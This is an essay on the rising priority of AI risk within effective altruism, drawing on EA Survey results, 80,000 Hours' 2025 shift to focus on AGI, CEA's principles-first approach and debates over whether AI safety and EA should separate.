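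The supplement to the 2022 survey suggests how much a movement's causes affect who joins it. Most respondents said that EA's general ideas had mattered more to them than its particular causes. But Jamie E and Moss report that almost a third (31.5%) thought they probably wouldn't have got involved if EA hadn't been doing much about the causes they cared about. So as AI risk becomes more prominent, it should attract some people and put off others.

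There is little sign, though, that recent recruits favour AI risk in particular. In the 2022 data, after adjusting for engagement and other traits, newer members gave higher ratings to most causes, but not to animal welfare.

### Does the engagement scale favour AI work?

Moss gave some support to Grayden's objection that the scale favours direct work. In the comments on Todd's post, Moss accepted that two of the scale's examples, working at an EA organisation and attending EA Global, filter for longtermism more directly than EA Forum membership does. If the people who award these jobs and conference places favour longtermists, the people the scale counts as engaged will be more likely to be longtermists.

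Todd had anticipated the problem and tried other measures, finding that Forum users, employees of EA organisations and people who had been involved for longer all leaned towards longtermist causes too. Employment is a weak test, since it is part of what critics object to. Forum use is a better one. The engagement scale doesn't mention the Forum, yet Rethink Priorities found that Forum membership was the best predictor of high engagement in 2019. Moss, in reply to Grayden, cited better evidence still, which is that people who have taken the Giving What We Can pledge also lean longtermist.

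In 2019, about 450 respondents placed themselves at the highest level of engagement, but only 207 worked at an EA organisation. More than half of the most engaged respondents must therefore have qualified in some other way, such as by running a local group.

Bias in the scale can't explain why the average rose across the whole sample, because that average doesn't use the scale. It also doesn't easily explain the rise within both groups. If AI supporters had simply moved into the upper group as more AI jobs appeared, the average rating in the group they left would have fallen, but it rose.

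### What might have persuaded people

Even if persuasion explains much of the rise, people may not have been weighing the causes on equal terms. Commenting on the 2022 results, Devon Fritz cited a review by Joel Tan which found that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, supplied 72% of the funding for building the EA community. Fritz said that most of the funding went to longtermism, so it should be no surprise that longtermism had many supporters. Fritz found it all the more impressive that global health had stayed at or near the top. Another commenter, Vaipan, similarly complained that 80,000 Hours had strongly promoted careers in AI safety and filled its job board with them.

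Moss agreed that dividing each cause's support by its share of community-building funding would put global health ahead on nearly every measure, but doubted that the adjustment made sense. Much of that funding isn't spent on changing members' minds, and the spending that is meant to do so probably has quickly diminishing returns. Moss also guessed that much of the pull towards longtermism comes from the example of influential people and organisations, who would still have influence with less money.

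Moss is right about the arithmetic, since dividing by funding assumes that twice the money wins twice the supporters. Fritz's broader point still holds, because prestige and jobs can influence a debate just as money can. In 2020, respondents who had changed their minds or learned something important about how to have an impact credited 80,000 Hours more often than anything else, by a very large margin. Good arguments, a well-funded platform for them, or both could explain this.

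The ideas associated with high ratings of AI risk are also less common than its popularity might suggest. In 2022, 66% of respondents were comfortable with low-probability, high-impact projects, but only 46% agreed that the very long-term future matters most, and 37% disagreed. More respondents rejected risk neutrality than accepted it (41% to 37%). Only 27% thought that most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital minds.

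These beliefs hardly changed over the next two years. Agreement that the long-term future matters most fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and agreement about digital minds rose by about as much. AI risk's rating still went up, so people adopting longtermism is unlikely to explain the latest part of the rise. Progress in AI is a more obvious explanation, since it can alarm people whatever they think about the distant future. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while the 2022 survey was still running, so that year's responses largely came before people had seen the advances of the next two years.

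## Is AI safety growing, or is effective altruism narrowing?

EAs mostly agree that AI risk has become more prominent in the movement, but disagree about whether that is good. Supporters of the shift think a community that claims to follow evidence should change its priorities as AI advances, and that the shift sends people to a field that needs them. Critics think one cause is crowding out the rest and making dissent harder. Both could be partly right, because the field of AI safety can grow while the EA community narrows.

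### Moving with the evidence

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 while still advising people on many others. In March 2025, Bowerman (2025) announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that the organisation would put its proactive effort into AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Bowerman argued that AGI by 2030 is plausible, that governments haven't yet settled the laws and norms for it, and that few people work on the risks. On this view, an organisation that wants careers to do as much good as possible should steer more people into that work while there is still time. A month later, 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) described the same plan but gave a looser date for AGI, "within the next decade".

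The commenter zdgroff, who works on AI full-time and is mostly persuaded of longtermism, was disappointed. In zdgroff's view, existential risk outranks animal welfare and global health only if one gives great weight to the far future. Ranking it first may even require what philosophers call fanaticism, which means letting tiny chances of enormous payoffs decide what to do. Given that doubt, zdgroff argued, an organisation that recruits people through a general wish to do good shouldn't commit everything to one cause. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied that the risks from AGI are high enough to justify the priority without fanaticism, though perhaps not without some concern for future people.

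So a lot depends on how likely a catastrophe is. It doesn't take a fanatic to worry about a one-in-ten chance of disaster, though it might for a one-in-a-million chance. It also matters how much an extra person or dollar reduces the risk. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, thought that work against factory farming looks much more cost-effective if one counts only near-term benefits.

The claim that AI safety needs people is also less clear-cut than it was. In September 2023, David Manheim thought "high hundreds" had been a fair estimate of the number working on it six months earlier, but governments had since started hiring. Two years later, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025) described a field with its own institutions and rapidly growing fellowships, where some employers offered technical researchers starting packages of about $1 million a year, including equity. AI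 safety groups were often displacing EA groups on university campuses. These are impressions and guesses, but they suggest that the field can now recruit without EA's help.

MacAskill still thought EAs had something to add to AI safety. Many of the most influential people in the field are at least close to EA, and he credited their habit of looking for important work that almost nobody is doing. However, many of them started when the field was small and overlapped heavily with EA, so their success is weak evidence about whether future recruits need EA.

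MacAskill proposes that EA take on the broader task of making the transition to a world with AGI go well, rather than fade away or retreat to its original causes. It would continue its work on global health, animals, AI safety and biosecurity, and add areas such as the welfare of AI systems, the use of AI to seize political power, and the governance of space. MacAskill suggested giving the new areas at least 30% of the teaching curriculum and, for now, about 15% of EAs' working effort. It is hard to say whether this would broaden or narrow the movement, since six of the eleven additions on MacAskill's illustrative list have AI in their names.

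Leaders in AI safety and existential risk seem to want a similar change in their own field. Of 59 surveyed in February 2026, 43 wanted more effort on scenarios in which people use AI to take over. The group slightly favoured putting less effort into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, mainly because of those who expected AGI later. The respondents were attendees at an invitation-only summit, and one critic complained that the organisers had picked people with similar views and given them memos arguing for more work on the scenarios in which people use AI to take over.

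### Whose priorities do the leaders represent?

For years, critics of EA's leaders had cited the EA Survey as evidence that the leaders' priorities differed from the community's. In 2020 Todd used the 2019 survey to answer them, comparing the top causes of engaged respondents with how the roughly 30 attendees of the Leaders Forum would ideally divide resources.

| | Longtermist | Near-term | Meta |
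|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders Forum, ideal share of resources | 54% | 24% | 20% |
| Survey, top engagement level only, top cause | 48% | 24% | 28% |
| Survey, upper two engagement levels, top cause | 43% | 33% | |

Among moderately engaged respondents, by contrast, the most common top causes were global poverty (29.8%) and climate change (19.5%). Todd concluded that the leaders represented the most engaged 1,000 to 2,000 people fairly well, and that the real gap was between those people and everyone newer or less involved. Todd thought that presenting EA to newcomers as a movement about poverty or climate change wouldn't close the gap and could feel like a bait and switch.

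As Todd acknowledged, the match is less exact than it looks, because the leaders divided a budget while the survey respondents named a favourite cause.

Commenters raised the more basic objection that both groups are selected. Organisers choose who attends the forum, and engaged members are those who found the community congenial enough to stay. Denise Melchin expected people who weren't longtermists to report less engagement, or to stop calling themselves EAs, even if their donations and career plans hadn't changed. Michael Plant added that if the leaders had changed the community's priorities, the match would be "a cause for remorse, not celebration". Plant proposed inviting a more representative group to the forum.

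Todd conceded that the leaders might have caused the shift, but thought decisions should suit the community as it is. His figures rebut the charge that thirty insiders were at odds with the movement's most committed members, but they can't show what those members would have believed under different leaders.

Robinson (2024), in *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA*, worried about the same loop. Robinson had just become chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the EA Global conferences and the EA Forum. Robinson wrote that people could cite a survey of leaders as a reason to focus on existential risk, then invite more people focused on existential risk to the next leaders' meeting, and so get the same answer again.

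### Singer, Plant and the case for a broad movement

The philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1970s essay on our duties to the global poor helped inspire EA, was worried about its direction well before the latest surge of interest in AI. Oxford Political Review's *Is AI Safety 'Rather Speculative Long-Termism'?* (2019) quotes him as saying that too many resources were arguably going into "rather speculative long-termism". He thought that if EAs kept concentrating on a malevolent AI takeover, they would have "a very narrow movement".

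Singer didn't want the work to stop. In *Peter Singer on being provocative, EA, how his moral views have changed*, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2019) summarised his worry as extinction risks becoming the public face of EA. He argued in the interview that most charitable money comes from large numbers of people giving modest or fairly large amounts, so a movement that hopes to transform philanthropy has to appeal to them. He thought a broad movement would also help longtermists. He had seen people join the animal movement because they loved cats and dogs, then learn about the far greater suffering on farms and start working on that. People who came to EA to fight poverty might similarly go on to work on the long-term future.

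Robinson's own career followed a similar pattern. A friend spent years trying to interest Robinson in AI safety without mentioning EA, and failed. Robinson later took a research job at Open Philanthropy, attracted by its aim of doing as much good as possible and its work on global health, and was persuaded of the importance of AI safety only after long conversations with people who shared those values. This is only one case, but the many survey respondents who switched from global poverty to AI risk also fit the pattern.

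Part of Singer's argument is now dated, though, because Singer assumed that few people would respond to appeals about AI. By 2025, MacAskill found that writing on AI attracted far more interest than EA's other topics. Koehler accepted that 80,000 Hours would lose some of its old audience but hoped to gain a new one, including older people and people motivated by urgency. Koehler also argued that even a smaller audience could do more good, because some careers matter so much more than others.

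In *The marketing gap and a plea for moral inclusivity*, Plant complained that EA often advertised itself as a way to help people in poverty, and that newcomers then discovered that many EAs had other priorities. Plant wanted EA organisations to say openly which problems they thought most important, and the movement as a whole to list the most important problems under a range of moral views without endorsing any of them. Plant argued that even people who were sure of their moral theory should support an inclusive movement, because it would probably do better by that theory's standards.

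That last step needs more support, because someone who thinks AI matters a hundred times more than anything else could reasonably prefer a small movement devoted to AI. An inclusive movement would be better by that person's standards only if it brought in enough extra talent, or corrected enough mistakes, to make up for the effort spent on other causes.

80,000 Hours has now done the first thing Plant asked for and moved further from the second. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, defended the change, arguing that an adviser with strong views should be open about them. A commenter called Jason replied that an adviser must first choose whether to steer people towards those views. Therapists have opinions too, but most try not to steer their clients. A careers adviser can likewise believe that AI comes first and still help someone compare several causes.

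### Jobs, events and money

The objections to 80,000 Hours' decision were often about losing a service. In 2020, 80,000 Hours had planned to put about 20% of its effort into problems outside its main priorities, such as global health and factory farming. Under the 2025 plan, it would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, though it would keep its existing articles online and continue to list some other jobs. A commenter called Rockwell thought newer organisations couldn't quickly replace thirteen years of experience and trust, and wanted the AI work launched under a separate name. Moss and colleagues had found evidence of that trust in the winter of 2023–24, when respondents trusted 80,000 Hours much more than CEA, by 0.88 standard deviations.

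Noah Birnbaum, who helped run the EA group at the University of Chicago, said its organisers would probably stop sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for careers advice. Others suggested Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, two smaller advice services. *80 000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* accepts that the change might be justified but objects to the lack of transparency and community input.

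Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours answered that the organisation had limited staff and a website that didn't convey how urgent its advisers thought AI was. Work on nuclear weapons and pandemics would still count where it helped the world get through the arrival of AGI. This is a reasonable defence of one organisation's choice, but it doesn't remove Rockwell's worry about the movement, because even if 80,000 Hours is right to specialise, everyone else may be left without a general adviser.

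Jobs can also change what people say they believe. In 2023 Vaipan argued that someone struggling to find work might turn to AI out of necessity, because that was where the funding was.

CEA says it is committed to breadth. Its "principles-first" approach, as Robinson described it, promotes four principles instead of a favoured cause:

- Helping more people matters more than helping fewer.
- Finding the truth matters more than defending one's own ideas.
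- Help should go to those who need it most, however distant or different they are.
- Time and money are limited, so choices have costs.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) reaffirmed its principles-first approach in *Stewardship* in March 2025, soon after 80,000 Hours announced its change. Robinson acknowledged that the approach wasn't neutral. Most of CEA's money came from an Open Philanthropy team concerned with global catastrophic risks, and Robinson thought it would be wrong to spend that team's grant on a conference purely about animal welfare. Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting more attention than any other cause, but worried that this could go too far.

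The 2023 EA Global conferences give a rough measure of the tilt. About a third of the main-stage content covered general topics such as choosing between causes. The table compares the remaining content with how respondents to that winter's survey wanted EA's resources divided, excluding the survey's "other" category.

| | Cause-specific content at EA Global | Survey respondents' preferred split |
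|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, including AI | 64% | 42% |
| Global health and development | 21% | 32% |
| Animal welfare | 15% | 26% |

Some of the gap is to be expected, because conference sessions aren't the same as resources and conference-goers are more engaged than the average respondent. The gap still supports the critics' impression that EA's public events lean further towards existential risk than its members do.

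Robinson argued that CEA shouldn't simply mirror the survey, because respondents haven't all thought equally hard about causes and the community is "CEA’s team, not its customers". That is a fair reason not to run a conference by vote. But the alternatives Robinson listed were the views of staff, funders and heavily involved experts, whom critics suspect of agreeing with one another too much.

The critics' case is weaker for direct spending. About half the money still goes to global health, according to the rough 2026 estimate of effective giving. The tilt towards AI is clearest in conferences and careers advice, which shape who joins EA and what newcomers hear. So a global health charity may have plenty of donors even if its staff feel out of place at EA Global.

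### Should the two communities separate?

Some people think AI safety and EA would both benefit from some distance. Barnes (2023), in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, tentatively proposed that AI safety expand among AI researchers and that EA expand in other causes and as a movement in its own right, rather than the two growing into each other. The model was global health, which existed long before EA and doesn't depend on it. A commenter called lilly put EA's 2021 spending on global health at $400 million, about 0.6% of the nearly $70 billion in worldwide development assistance for health.

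The comparison also shows why EA might lose its global health people first, since they have many other places to go. At EA Global, lilly had met some who were no longer sure the event was for them. Nick Laing, who works in global health, applied only after asking the organisers how many others from the field would be there. For a conference in Boston, the organisers estimated that global health would make up about 10% of attendees and 15% of the content.

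MacAskill supported separating AI safety from EA in 2023 because he feared that "AI safety will end up eating EA". EA would still be valuable if AI progress slowed, or if the case for AI safety was wrong in some important way. Plant compared EA to a university, where students learn what they need and leave, and the university carries on with the next cohort.

The main drawback would be fewer conversations between people who disagree. Robinson pointed out that AI safety advocates had asked animal campaigners for advice on regulation and on getting companies to make voluntary commitments. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wanted more overlap between the two fields because AI safety researchers had written so little about what advanced AI would mean for animals.

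Some separation is happening without a plan, as people drop the EA label. *The soul of EA is in trouble* objects to EAs rebranding themselves as AI safety people, though it concedes that the label has negative associations and that many who drop it aren't making a mistake. In the 2023–24 survey, 31% of respondents had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects. The researchers asked about this because of the FTX collapse, so the change can't all be attributed to AI.

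### What would a monoculture look like?

If effective altruism is narrowing to AI safety, support for every other cause should be falling and members should disagree less. If AI safety is growing without that narrowing, support for AI risk as a priority should be rising while other causes keep their supporters.

Animal welfare's rising rating is the clearest evidence against the view that effective altruism is narrowing to AI. Jamie E and Moss found that the rating rose substantially between 2015 and 2022, and it rose again by 2024, when global health also remained level with AI risk. Climate change and mental health did lose ground. But if the movement were narrowing to AI, it should have lost interest in animal welfare too, since most arguments for prioritising AI give no special reason to care about farmed animals.

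Members' views also still vary widely. In 2022, at least half of respondents thought each cause on the list deserved significant resources or more. When respondents divided up a budget a year later, Jamie E and Moss estimated that about 28% would give nothing to wild animal welfare, and that for every other cause the share was at most about 10%. Answers on longtermism fell into two clusters, for and against. Highly engaged respondents were more likely than others to say they had learned a lot from EAs with different priorities. If they had stopped listening, one would expect the opposite.

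Most of this evidence describes a single year, but a monoculture develops over time. A better test would compare the spread of ratings across survey waves and count the dissenters who have left. Ratings also can't show whether new jobs and conference sessions are going mostly to AI.

Ratings also don't measure how hard it is to disagree. MacAskill reported in 2023 feeling social pressure to hold certain beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI, but he also thought that core researchers were often more uncertain and open to different views than they seemed from outside. People who agree that AI matters most can still disagree sharply about what to do. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, one person says they no longer identify as an EA because most of EA's money and influence seemed to back building superintelligence "safely" instead of refusing to race towards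 it.

The complaints in the 2023–24 community survey point to a real but limited problem. Roughly 49 people blamed too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism, in 16% of the written answers. They were about 12% of all 398 respondents. People who wrote answers were less satisfied than those who didn't, by 1.15 points on a ten-point scale, so Moss and colleagues warned against applying the percentages to the whole community. Among complaints about cause priorities that didn't mention AI, most were about neglect of animals or global health. When the team included less important reasons, diversity and inclusion came up most often, in 38% of answers.

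Narrowing could also keep people from joining. zdgroff argued against 80,000 Hours' decision by citing the almost one in three respondents who probably wouldn't have joined an EA that neglected their causes (57% probably would have). zdgroff also said that existential risk isn't most EAs' top cause, but that depends on how one treats ties. In 2022, only 38% gave their highest rating to longtermist causes alone, but 64% gave it to at least one longtermist cause.

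The answers about joining don't specifically support the older causes, because some of these people may have come for AI and would have stayed away from a movement devoted to malaria nets. The answers also come only from people who joined, so they leave out anyone who looked at EA in 2025, saw a movement about AI and decided against joining.
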